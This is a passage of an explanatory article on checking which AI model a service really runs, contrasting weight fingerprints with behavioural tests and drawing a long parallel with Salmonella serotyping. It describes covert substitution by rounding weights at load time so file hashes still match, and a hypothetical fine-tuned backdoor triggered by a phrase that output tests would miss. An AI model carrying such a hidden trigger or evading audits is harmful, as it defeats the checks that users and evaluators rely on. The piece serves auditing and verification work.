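# Weight fingerprints and behavioural tests as identity checks on AI models: why they disagree and which to trust

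## Two ways to identify a microbe and two ways to identify a model

An identity check on an AI model tests whether the model behind a service is the one its provider names. Such checks are needed because most people use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, over the internet and see only the answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) describes relays and resellers, which act as middlemen, as a common route to these models, and their customers cannot directly verify that they get the model they pay for. A weight check examines the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine what the model computes. A behavioural check works from the outside, by sending the service questions and studying the answers.

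The two checks can disagree. Suppose a hospital tests a model, approves it and keeps a copy. A year later, an auditor obtains the weight file that the provider claims to use and finds it identical to the approved copy. The auditor then puts the original test questions to the public service, and the answers differ clearly from those the hospital recorded. The service may be running a different file, or it may be running the right file under software that handles the questions differently. The auditor can't tell which from the matching file and the changed answers alone.

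vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a real case of mishandled questions. vLLM is open-source software for running language models, and an engineer used it to run Kimi K2, a model whose weights its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes for anyone to download. The engineer tested this copy on a benchmark of 4,000 requests that counts valid tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to make outside software do something, such as run a search. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid calls, while the engineer's copy produced 218.

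Most of the shortfall came from formatting. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the user's text instead of replying to it. Moonshot's team fixed the formatting files that accompany the weights, without changing the weights themselves, and the count rose to about 1,000 (the engineer gives 1,007 in one place and 971 in another). Moonshot later looked at other companies that host its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a notice that accompanied the Kimi K2.6 model, reported that differences from Moonshot's official service were widespread.

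Bacteriologists too can identify a microbe by reading its genetic information or by testing a visible trait, and they have long experience of the two methods giving different answers.

### Serotypes and the genes behind them

An antigen is a molecule that the immune system can recognise, and bacteria carry many on their surface. An antibody is a protein that the immune system makes to bind a particular antigen. Members of one bacterial species can differ in their surface antigens, and a serotype is a group of microbes whose antigens react with antibodies in the same way.

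*Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, has more than 2,600 serotypes. Laboratories tell them apart by the O antigen, which is part of the cell's outer coat, and the H antigen, the protein of the flagella the cell swims with. Mileto, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Whole genome sequencing as a reliable alternative for Salmonella serotyping*, describe the standard test. A technician mixes bacteria from a pure colony with an antiserum, a liquid that contains antibodies to known antigens, and checks whether the cells clump. The technician starts with broad antisera and moves to specific ones until the reactions identify the antigens, which are written as a formula. In the formula for the serotype Typhimurium, 1,4,5,12:i:1,2, the numbers before the first colon stand for O antigens, and "i" and "1,2" stand for two forms of the H antigen. The full scheme covers 64 O and 114 H variants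 and takes more than 150 antisera, and even a trained reader can misjudge weak clumping.

Each antigen depends on the microbe's genes. A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the information for a trait, usually by specifying a protein. An organism's genotype is the set of gene versions it has at the places of interest in its DNA. Its phenotype is its detectable traits, such as shape, colour, growth and surface antigens. The two are connected by expression, the process by which a gene produces a detectable trait. A gene can be present without producing its trait. The *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022), from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), compares expression to an "on/off switch" and a "volume control". The entry for *phenotype* in the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) dictionary adds that the environment may also influence phenotype.

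*Salmonella* has a switch of this sort for its flagella. Typhimurium has two genes for flagellar protein, *fliC* and *fljB*, and a cell uses one at a time. *Salmonella Regulator STM0347 Mediates Flagellar Phase Variation via Hin Invertase* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism. A short segment of DNA can flip end to end. In one orientation, it turns on *fljB* and a neighbouring gene that shuts off *fliC*. In the other, *fljB* is off and the cell uses *fliC*. The segment flips in only one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 cells per generation, so a colony mostly displays one antigen although every cell has the genes for both.

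The switch can also stop working. Ido, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics of Salmonella enterica Serovar 4,[5],12:i:- as a Monophasic Variant*, studied 51 isolates (strains grown from separate samples) that never showed the second flagellar antigen. DNA tests did not find the region that holds its gene in 43 of them. The other eight had the whole region, with two small mutations, one of them in the enzyme that flips the segment. When the team put the mutations into ordinary Typhimurium strains, it could no longer select cells that showed the second antigen.

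Molecular serotyping predicts the serotype from the antigen genes instead of an antibody reaction. This avoids the need for antisera, which sometimes react with the wrong serotype, vary from batch to batch and are stocked only by specialised laboratories (*Advances in Molecular Serotyping and Subtyping of Escherichia coli*). *Comparison of xMAP Salmonella Serotyping Assay With Traditional Serotyping* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) timed both methods. Antibody typing took two to six days and required an hour of a technician's work per isolate. The gene test took six hours and required three and a half minutes of work per isolate, though its reagents cost 4.5 times as much.

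The gene test does not detect the antigen directly. In the eight jammed isolates, a test that looks only for the flagellar gene would find it and predict an antigen that the cells do not show. A closer reading of the DNA could have found the mutations responsible, once somebody knew what they did. Whether the antigen appears also depends on factors outside the DNA. Mileto and colleagues point out that some isolates need repeated regrowth in a soft medium before they show enough flagellar antigen to type. The methods still agree on most isolates. But a serotype is defined by how antigens react, and *Development and validation of a high-throughput agglutination assay* still ranks antibody methods as the gold standard for *E. coli*.

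### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The weights, often tens of billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. The software then picks one token, which is called sampling, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) contains a miniature example with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model's computation ends in a score for each word: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

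p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. At T = 1 the probabilities come to 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". Lowering T to 0.5 raises "cat" to 0.86, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46 for these, which its own formula does not give.)

Operators can also use greedy decoding, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) calls the simplest approach. It always picks the most likely token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2 in the example, "cat" rises to 0.73, "ball" rises to 0.27, and "car" never appears. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold, typically between 0.9 and 0.95. An observer who saw only the chosen words could easily mistake one model running under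 two of these settings for two different models, even though the weights and scores are the same.

Chance adds to the difficulty, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if each step has a 3% chance of drawing an implausible token, the chance of at least one in a 500-token answer is 1 − 0.97^500, or very nearly 1. Every token after an implausible one builds on it. Two runs of the same model on the same question can therefore diverge within a sentence. A behavioural check has to compare patterns over many answers, since a single pair can differ by chance alone.

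### Fine-tuning, quantisation and the serving stack

Between the end of training and the answer on a user's screen, a model can change at several points.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, for instance on legal documents or on examples of a preferred tone. It changes the model's weights before deployment, even when the model's everyday answers hardly change.

Quantisation means storing the weights, or computing with them, in fewer bits, which rounds them and slightly alters the outputs. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, at 51.8 GiB (a GiB is about a billion bytes) with 16 bits per weight and at 28.8 GiB in its 8-bit version. If a provider quantises in advance and saves a smaller file, inspecting the file will reveal the change. But a provider can also keep the original file and round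 the weights as the software loads them. The file on disk then still matches the reference, but the running computation does not. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats running a 4-bit model under a 16-bit label as the realistic way to cheat covertly, and found that how visible the change is in the answers depends on the model and the question.

The serving stack is everything between the weights and the user. It includes the inference software that runs the model, the hardware, the sampling settings and any surrounding tools. It also includes the prompt template, which wraps the user's words in the markers that the model encountered in training, and the system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions and comes before the user's words. vLLM's problems with Kimi K2 arose in the template. Moonshot's official service has further parts that do not come with the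 download. They correct badly formed labels on earlier tool calls before the labels reach the model, and they prevent the model from calling a tool that the request did not offer. The software developer Simon Willison complained in 2025 that open models tend to arrive as weights plus loose instructions for running them on a single platform, and that even knowing a host's quantisation may not be enough to predict how the model will perform there.

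The developer determines how much of this an outsider can inspect. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight if the developer supplies the complete weights and whatever is needed to run them on any input. Anyone with enough hardware can then build a reference model, a known copy to compare with a suspect one. A closed model is available only through a hosted service, so an auditor without the provider's cooperation can examine only its answers.

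### The correspondence

| | Bacteria | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stored information | Sequence of the antigen genes | Weights |
| What turns it into something visible | Expression | Serving stack |
| Test of the visible result | Antibody reaction | Output test |

Molecular serotyping and weight checks both examine the top row. Fine-tuning changes that row too, while quantisation can change either the top row or the middle one, depending on when the provider does the rounding. The parallel is loose, and later sections examine its limits.

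### False alarms and power

An endpoint is the address at which a provider answers requests to a named model. Any check on endpoints makes mistakes, and two rates describe them. The false-alarm rate is how often the check flags an endpoint that serves the named model, and power is how often it flags one that serves something else.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 endpoints, 100 of which serve a model other than the one they name. That proportion is plausible, since *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the endpoints offering Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, deviated from the reference weights. A check with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80% would flag 80 of the 100 substitutes and 10 of the 200 genuine endpoints, so 80 of its 90 flags would be correct. It would also miss 20 substitutes. If only 20 of the 300 endpoints were substitutes, the same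 check would flag 16 of them and 14 of the 280 genuine endpoints, so nearly half of its flags would be false. A flag is therefore not proof of substitution, and how likely it is to be correct depends on how common substitution is.

Neither rate is fixed for a given check. Power depends on what the provider swaps in and how often. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) plots the power of several methods against the share of responses that come from a 4-bit copy of the claimed model.

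The false-alarm rate depends on how honest providers run their services. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises several existing checks for comparing a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, because an honest provider's change of deployment then looks like a substitution. Miao's own test can reject an endpoint running the same model after a change of configuration. In the example with 200 honest endpoints, suppose 40 add a system prompt that the reference lacked, and the check flags half of them, or 20. It still flags 5% of the other 160, which is 8. False alarms rise from 10 to 28, so the real false-alarm rate is 14% rather than the advertised 5%.

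## Where gene sequencing and antibody tests disagree in bacteria

A hospital laboratory in Pavia, Italy, measured how often sequencing and antibody tests give different serotypes. Mileto and colleagues collected 282 *Salmonella* isolates from patients between 2021 and 2024, mostly from faeces and the rest mainly from blood and urine. They typed each isolate with antisera, sequenced its genome, and used two programs, SeqSero2 and SISTR, to predict the serotype from the sequence.

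Sequencing and the antibody test both gave a result for 248 isolates. The antibody test and the two programs all agreed on 236 of these, or 95%, and differed on 12. Only sequencing gave a result for the other 34 isolates.

The table shows the 12 differences. "Monophasic" means that a strain shows one flagellar antigen where its close relatives show two.

| Isolates | Antibody test | SeqSero2 | SISTR |
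|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Serotype name | Same name | Antigen formula without a name |
| 1 | Typhimurium | Typhimurium | Monophasic Typhimurium |
| 1 | Chincol | Enteritidis | Enteritidis |
| 1 | Colindale | Strathcona | Strathcona |
| 1 | Stanley | Formula 4:d:- without a name | Monophasic Typhimurium |

In eight of the 12, SISTR identified the antigens but did not name a serotype, so only four isolates received conflicting identifications. SeqSero2 matched the antibody test on one of the four, which leaves three isolates, about 1% of the 248, where neither program matched it. Even on the isolate typed as Stanley, SeqSero2 came close, because its result, 4:d:-, resembles Stanley's formula without the second flagellar antigen.

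The 34 isolates that only sequencing could type are weaker evidence for sequencing than they seem. Some clumped without any antiserum or did not clump at all, but for others the laboratory did not stock the right antiserum. The paper reports that SeqSero2 did significantly better than antibodies, with a McNemar's test statistic of 34. The formula is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b is the number of isolates that only sequencing could type and c is the number that only antibodies could type, so b = 34 and c = 0 give 34. The statistic therefore compares how often each method returned an answer, and the study had no third method to show whether the 34 extra answers were right.

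### How SeqSero2 and SISTR work

The kind of sequencing machine used in Pavia produces a very large number of short, overlapping fragments of a genome, called reads, which software then has to interpret.

SeqSero2 looks for the genes that determine the antigens, which are the flagellar genes *fliC* and *fljB* and a cluster of genes that builds the O antigen. It compares them with a library of known alleles (versions of each gene), combines the matches into an antigen formula, and uses the formula to look up the serotype. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), who include the program's developers, explain in *Salmonella serotypes in the genomic era* that the program uses only the antigen genes so that its results stay as close as possible to traditional serotypes.

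SISTR also examines the antigen genes, but it adds a comparison of the core genome, the genes that nearly all *Salmonella* strains share. It finds the strain's closest relatives among genomes of known serotype and uses them as further evidence. *Population structure analysis of Salmonella serovar Muenchen to redefine geno-serotyping* (2026) describes its three outputs: a serotype based on the antigen genes, a serotype based on the core genome, and a consensus of the two. ("Serovar" is another word for serotype.)

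The programs can disagree because they use different evidence. If a strain has a different flagellar gene from its closest relatives, its antigen genes indicate one serotype and its core genome indicates another.

The programs can also disagree because they process the reads differently. SISTR needs an assembled genome, in which software has joined the reads into long stretches, while SeqSero2 can work from the reads themselves. *Genome-based Salmonella serotyping as the new gold standard* (Banerji, Simon and colleagues, 2020) describes an isolate at Germany's national reference laboratory that showed only one flagellar antigen. A transposon, a piece of DNA that can move around the genome, had inserted itself into *fljB* and probably disabled it. SeqSero and its successor SeqSero2 both predicted two flagellar antigens from the raw reads, because all the pieces of the gene were there. Both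 predicted one from the assembled genome, where the interruption was visible. But in another isolate, which lacked part of *fljB*, SeqSero2 was right using the raw reads and wrong using the assembled genome.

The Muenchen study, from the US Food and Drug Administration and the University of Maryland, found a similar problem on a larger scale. The team took 1,963 genomes that a public database had labelled as serotype Muenchen using SeqSero2. When they assembled the genomes and ran SeqSero2 again, 106 results differed from the labels. SeqSero2 now identified 90 of those genomes as Valdosta, which differs from Muenchen in one flagellar antigen. Mileto and colleagues suspect that a difference in assembly may also explain their Typhimurium result.

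### Why the genes and the antibodies disagree

Some bacteria carry an intact antigen gene but do not express it. Banerji and colleagues compared SeqSero with antibody typing on 520 isolates and found that it gave the wrong antigen formula for five. All five had most or all of a flagellar gene but did not show its antigen, and three belonged to a variant of the serotype Choleraesuis that does not express *fliC*. The serotype Gallinarum also has the same flagellar gene as Enteritidis but never makes flagella, so antibody tests can distinguish the two but antigen genes cannot. SeqSero2S, a newer version of the program, checks for an additional gene that many Enteritidis strains have and reports "Gallinarum or Enteritidis" if that gene is missing.

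In other strains a mutation has disabled the gene, as the transposon did in the German isolate. SeqSero2 can account for a mutation whose effect is already known. For example, it detects a seven-letter DNA deletion that inactivates the gene responsible for O:5, an antigen that some Typhimurium strains lack, although not every strain without O:5 has that deletion. The program is less informative about flagellar antigens. Deng and colleagues state that if *fljB* is present but has a point mutation (a change to a single DNA letter) or is not expressed, both versions of SeqSero2 will report the ordinary two-antigen serotype.

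Phase variation, the switching between two flagellar antigens, can cause a disagreement even when nothing is broken, because the technician has to search for the antigen that most of the colony is not showing. One method is to grow the bacteria in soft agar containing antiserum to the antigen already found. The antiserum holds back the cells that show it, and cells that have switched can swim away. Banerji and colleagues say typing the flagellar antigens can take up to seven days, compared with a few hours for the O antigen. If the technician misses the second antigen, the antibody result will be incomplete and the gene-based prediction will look wrong. Some O antigens vary too. The official scheme lists 39 pairs of serotypes that differ only in whether they have antigen O:6. When researchers tested strains from five of these pairs, every strain expressed O:6 variably, which suggests the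 pairs were never distinct serotypes.

Antisera can also react with the wrong antigen, because closely related serotypes have similar antigens and an antiserum raised against one may bind to another. Mileto and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the isolate that the antibody test identified as Colindale and both programs identified as Strathcona. They also suggest that the isolate expressed one of its antigens too weakly to react. They could not settle such cases, partly because they lacked some antisera. Banerji and colleagues cite a 2007 figure that, on average, 82% of antibody typing results were correct worldwide and 89% in Europe. Antibody typing is the gold standard, but it may be wrong when sequencing disagrees with it.

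Some strains clump without any antiserum, which makes the antibody test useless. Many of these are called "rough", from the look of their colonies. They have lost the long sugar chains that form the O antigen and normally help keep the cells apart. Sequencing can often still identify them. In the German study, SeqSero predicted a serotype for five of six rough isolates. The sixth lacked *wzy*, a gene needed to build the chains, and the DNA around it, so the program could report only the flagellar antigens.

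A prediction from sequence also depends on the library of known alleles. If the library has no close match for a gene, the program may report the wrong antigen or none. The genes responsible for some antigens are unknown. Deng and colleagues therefore proposed a simplified scheme that provisionally drops 178 serotypes and merges 58 others into more common ones. They dropped 84 of the 178 because they could not determine the exact antigen formula and 66 because no reference sequence was available. The scheme loses little in practice, because the changes affect none of the 56 serotypes that accounted for 90% of the 90,863 genomes they surveyed from 2018 to 2023. But they accept that merging serotypes could hide an outbreak of a rare variant if laboratories relied on the serotype alone.

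Finally, many recorded disagreements come from clerical errors. *Identification of Salmonella for public health surveillance using whole genome sequencing* (Ashton, Nair and colleagues, 2016) compared the two approaches on 6,887 isolates in England and found 271 mismatches. It traced 119 of these to laboratory errors, such as mislabelled samples and antigen formulas that staff had misread or miscopied. Another 26 probably came from mistakes in the reference database. The remaining 126, less than half, reflected a real limit of the sequencing method.

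### The *Salmonella* Infantis variants

Since 2014, Italian laboratories have been finding a strain of *Salmonella* in poultry that is hard to classify. The common serotype Infantis has the formula 6,7:r:1,5. The isolates showed the same flagellar antigens, r and 1,5, but did not react with antisera to the O antigens 6 and 7. The classification matters to farmers because European rules require control measures when Infantis is found in breeding flocks. In Italy these include destroying or slaughtering infected birds and disposing of their eggs.

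Petrin, Tiengo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncommon Salmonella Infantis Variants with Incomplete Antigenic Formula*, examined 31 of these variants, 20 from animals and 11 from food, along with one ordinary Infantis strain. They first ran a gene test that uses *wzy* to recognise the O antigen of Infantis. It was positive for nine variants, which had the marker gene but did not show the antigen. For the other 22, both the gene test and the antibody test were negative for the O antigen, and neither identified the strain as Infantis.

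Predicting the antigens from the whole genome did little better. The software identified the Infantis O antigen in only four of the 31 variants. It assigned four others to a different serotype, Gege, and could not determine the O antigen of the remaining 23.

Petrin and colleagues then looked for evidence outside the antigen genes. All 31 variants had *usg*, a marker gene for Infantis, and most had the same pattern of drug resistance as the Infantis strains that circulate in chickens. When the team compared the core genomes, the variants did not form a separate group. The team described them as genetically indistinguishable from ordinary Infantis, but had only one ordinary strain for comparison. A separate study, *Occurrence of a New Variant of Salmonella Infantis Lacking Somatic Antigen* (Alessiani, La Bella and colleagues, 2023), found six more isolates with the same incomplete formula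 in southern Italy, and genomic analysis identified all six as Infantis too.

It is still unclear what silenced the O antigen. Twenty-six of the 32 strains formed rough colonies, which usually means damage to the O-antigen genes, but the roughness did not correlate with the absence of *wzy*. Many other genes help build the antigen, and any of them could be the cause.

"Sequencing" therefore covers two different tests, which give different results for the Infantis variants. One reads the antigen genes to predict what antibodies will detect, and it fails if those genes are damaged or missing. The other compares the rest of the genome to show which strains a microbe descends from, and it still works when the antigen genes have changed. An inspector checking whether a flock has the Infantis strain that the rules are meant to control needs the second test.

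### England's switch to sequencing

England's public health agency, now the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), was an early adopter of routine sequencing. For a year it used both sequencing and antibody tests to type every human *Salmonella* isolate it received, then made sequencing its standard method in April 2015.

The agency chose to rely mainly on the sequence type instead of trying to reproduce the antibody test. The sequence type is a label based on seven genes that do routine work in the cell and are unrelated to the surface antigens. Isolates with identical versions of all seven have the same sequence type. Related strains tend to inherit the same antigens, so the agency could use a table built from earlier antibody results to translate most sequence types into serotypes. This worked for 96% of the isolates that Ashton and colleagues compared.

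Inferring serotype from sequence type works poorly when close relatives show different antigens. All 126 real mismatches in their study arose because two serotypes had the same sequence type. Banerji and colleagues had particular trouble with Typhimurium. Of 52 isolates that showed both flagellar antigens, 20 belonged to a sequence type that consists mostly of monophasic strains, which show only one, so the table misclassified them. Comparing thousands of core genes instead of seven did not help, because the isolates still grouped by sequence type rather than by antigen.

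For several years the English laboratory kept antibody tests for difficult cases. *The Transformation of Reference Microbiology Methods and Surveillance for Salmonella* (Chattaway, Dallman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17,899 results from April 2016 to March 2018. The laboratory identified the serotype of 89.1% from the sequence type and reported the other 10.9% based on their antigens. Staff ran antibody tests when a sequence type was new, when it covered more than one serotype, when the sample contained a mixture of bacteria, or when the hospital that sent it had reported a conflicting result. They added a new sequence type to the table only after antibody tests had confirmed the serotype of at least three isolates. Even with these extra checks, the average time to a result fell from about 20 days to 10.

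The laboratory later found a way to do without antibodies. Chattaway, Langridge and Wain (2021), in *Salmonella nomenclature in the genomic era*, analysed 46,268 isolates and examined the sequence types that covered more than one serotype. Sequence type 20 includes Brandenburg and Sandiego, which differ in a flagellar antigen. Their genomes fell into two separate groups, so the researchers kept both names and used the antigen genes to tell them apart. Sequence type 1985 includes Bahati and Durham, which differ in an O antigen. Their genomes were thoroughly mixed, so the researchers called them all Durham, the more common name. This approach gave a serotype name to 99.96% of isolates. Antibodies would not necessarily have given the same names, since the researchers had chosen to drop some antibody distinctions, such as the one between Bahati and Durham.

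*Evaluation of Genomic Typing Methods in the Salmonella Reference Laboratory* (Chattaway, Painset and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 the laboratory had stopped using antibodies to type *Salmonella* altogether. Public Health Microbiology Laboratories Colindale's *Bacteriology Reference Department user manual 2026* (2026) describes the current service as sequencing that gives a "sequence type and inferred serovar". Some hospitals that send in samples may still use antibodies, since UKHSA's referral form, *Gastrointestinal Bacteria Culture Referral* (2025), has boxes for flagellar antigens. Elsewhere antibody typing is still widespread. Petrin and colleagues call it by far the most common method among laboratories responsible for *Salmonella* surveillance.

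### Tracing outbreaks and predicting reactions

English investigators trust sequencing to trace outbreaks. They look beyond the serotype and count single-letter differences between genomes, known as SNPs. If each isolate in a group is within five SNPs of at least one other, they treat the patients as likely to have been infected by a common source. Two isolates in the same group can be much further apart, because they may be connected only through others. In one long outbreak linked to eggs from Poland, the largest difference within a single cluster was 37 SNPs.

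Sequencing can distinguish between bacteria that an antibody test assigns to the same serotype. In 2012, people in several countries fell ill with Salmonella serotype Newport after eating watermelon. The outbreak isolates differed from one another by at most one SNP, and from the nearest isolate outside the outbreak by several thousand. Newport includes several lineages, so two patients with the same serotype may have caught only distantly related bacteria. Tracing an outbreak by sequencing also doesn't depend on whether the bacteria express a particular antigen.

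Gene expression matters for predicting how a microbe or tissue will react. English laboratories search *Salmonella* genomes for genes that confer resistance to antibiotics, but they also grow some isolates in the presence of the drugs. They did this for 2,128 of the 17,899 isolates reported between 2016 and 2018, including every isolate of the serotype that causes typhoid. Chattaway and colleagues report that sequencing missed no resistant isolate among them, but that some isolates had a resistance mutation without showing resistance. A doctor who relied on the genes alone might therefore avoid a drug that would have worked.

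The same problem arises in matching human tissue for transplants. Most human cells carry HLA proteins on their surface, and these proteins vary from person to person. A recipient's immune system may attack a donor's cells if it recognises their HLA proteins as foreign. Laboratories now usually identify these proteins by sequencing the HLA genes, but a gene they find may produce no protein.

The international naming system for HLA deals with this by adding a letter to the names of alleles with unusual expression. N, for "null", marks an allele that produces no working protein on the cell. L marks low expression, S marks a protein that the cell releases instead of displaying, and Q marks an allele whose expression is in doubt. For example, A\*24:09N belongs to the A\*24 family but produces no working protein on the cell. Suppose a patient whose only A\*24 allele is A\*24:09N receives a transplant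 from a donor with the ordinary allele A\*24:02. The two would match if compared only by family, but the patient's immune system could treat the donor's protein as foreign because the patient's own cells have never displayed it.

The letter lets a laboratory predict a reaction from sequence, but only because somebody has already studied how that allele is expressed. An allele without a letter may still have abnormal expression that nobody has tested for. In a crossmatch, the laboratory instead tests for a reaction directly by mixing the recipient's serum with the donor's cells and looking for antibodies that bind to them. This detects only antibodies that the recipient already has, so it cannot rule out a reaction that develops after the transplant.

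## Stating the identity claim and recording the reference

An auditor of an AI service has to decide what counts as a match before choosing a test, because "the same model" can mean four different things and a service can meet one definition but not another.

### Four meanings of "the same model"

The strictest claim is that the suspect and reference models are the same file, bit for bit. An auditor can test this with a weight hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes. The claim covers only the stored file, and it can fail for trivial reasons. If an engineer splits one large weight file into ten smaller ones, or edits the descriptive text stored with the weights, the files differ even though every weight is the same.

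The same-computation claim concerns the running model. After any sequence of tokens x, the suspect and the reference must produce the same scores for the next token, apart from rounding. If z_s(x) and z_r(x) are the two lists of scores, then for every x and every token i in the vocabulary:

|z_s(x)_i − z_r(x)_i| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference that rounding can cause at the reference's own precision. We need this allowance because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the machine adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Different hardware adds in different orders, so an honest provider's scores may not match the reference to the last digit. But if the reference has 16-bit weights, ε should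 be too small to cover the much coarser rounding of an 8-bit copy. A customer who is happy with 8 bits should name the 8-bit copy as the reference.

The same-outputs claim compares probabilities. For a stated set of prompts and stated settings, the suspect's distribution of outputs must lie within a stated tolerance of the reference's. One common measure is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

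P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the reference and the suspect produce output y. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common.

In the earlier three-word example, the reference gave "cat", "ball" and "car" probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Suppose quantisation shifts the scores behind them from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 to 1.98, 1.01 and 0.10. The probabilities become 0.653, 0.247 and 0.100, a distance of about 0.006 from the reference. If the provider instead keeps the original weights but lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the probabilities become 0.864, 0.117 and 0.019, a distance of about 0.20. A test with a tolerance of 0.05 would therefore accept the quantised weights but reject the original weights at the lower temperature.

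The auditor must also state whether the tolerance applies to single tokens or to whole answers, because small differences accumulate. If two models' next-token distributions are never more than 0.006 apart, their distributions over 500-token answers can still be up to 0.95 apart (1 − 0.994^500).

The descent claim is true if the suspect's maker started from the reference's trained weights, however much they changed them afterwards. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of relatedness between models. Independent-origin models have no training in common. Same-series models share a design and a training process but differ in size, like Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have roughly 3 and 7 billion weights. Shared-base models come from the same pretrained model and diverged during later training.

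Two models can share a base without one descending from the other, as when both are fine-tunes of it. Chen and colleagues' similarity score is the same in whichever order the models are compared, so it can't show which is the parent. An auditor needs other evidence to establish that, such as release dates or training records.

### Seven cases

The table applies the four claims to seven suspects. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. A distilled imitation is a model trained on another model's outputs. In this table, the reference has 16-bit weights and runs without a system prompt, and any quantised version of it has been saved as a new file.

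| Suspect | Same file | Same computation | Same outputs | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-saved file, same weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8-bit copy | No | No | Depends on the tolerance | Yes |
| 4-bit copy | No | No | Depends on the tolerance; less likely than at 8 bits | Yes |
| Fine-tune | No | No | Perhaps on prompts unrelated to the new training | Yes |
| Merge | No | No | Unlikely | Yes, from each parent |
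| Distilled imitation | No | No | Perhaps on prompts like those in its training | No, unless it started from the reference's weights |
| Same file, new system prompt | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Yes |

The last row passes the same-computation test because the model still turns any given tokens into the same scores. The system prompt changes the input tokens. If this happened to the hospital's auditor, the matching file and the changed answers would be consistent.

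Other rows produce similar false conflicts. A weight hash rejects a 4-bit copy, but a lineage fingerprint should accept it because lineage fingerprints are designed to survive quantisation and fine-tuning. A good distilled imitation might pass a behavioural check but fail the lineage fingerprint check.

Two findings conflict only if one rules out the other. If an auditor has confirmed that a service runs the same computation as the reference, receives the same tokens and uses the same sampling settings, its outputs must closely match the reference outputs. If they don't, one of those confirmations is false or the auditor has made another mistake. If the auditor has confirmed only that the weight file matches, the outputs may differ without any such error, because the provider may round the weights while loading them.

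### Who needs which claim

A customer who pays for answers mostly needs the same-outputs claim, tested on requests like their own. A translation agency, for example, has no reason to care whether its host re-saved a file. But if the contract promises 16-bit precision, the agency needs the same-computation claim to know whether the host is providing it.

A licensor, who owns the rights to a model and sets the terms for using it, needs the descent claim. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that open-source licences can require people who distribute a modified model to credit its creators or to distribute it under comparable terms. To enforce such a term, the licensor has to show that the product contains a modified version of the licensed model. Comparing the two models' answers cannot settle this, because modification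 can change a model's answers, and a distilled imitation can give similar answers but may contain none of the original weights.

A safety evaluator should require the same computation, system prompt, tools and settings as in the original safety tests, because similar outputs on ordinary prompts can hide a dangerous change. Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model to give dangerous help whenever a request contains a certain phrase, and changes nothing else. If one request in 10,000 contains the phrase, the average distance between the old and new outputs is at most 0.0001, far too small for most tests to detect.

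What a regulator needs depends on the wording of the rule.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of a model called Llama 4 Maverick. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* noted that a model of that name was already second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Willison then added a correction. Meta's announcement had credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta had released.

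LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests. In a statement that Willison reproduced on 8 April, it said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its leaderboard policies and promised to rank the public version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

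The public version did much worse. According to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, it ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post quoted in the article put it in 32nd place.

A weight hash would not have protected anyone who chose Maverick for its ranking. The downloaded file would have matched Meta's published file exactly, but LMArena had ranked a different version. The descent claim may well have held too, since Meta presented both as versions of Maverick. The same-outputs claim, which mattered to these users, failed. Readers could not tell from the published contests alone how Meta had produced the difference, because a system prompt can make answers longer and add emoticons, as changed weights can. LMArena labelled the ranked version "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental",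 which distinguished it from the release, but people who repeated the result as "Maverick" lost that distinction.

### What the law counts as a modified model

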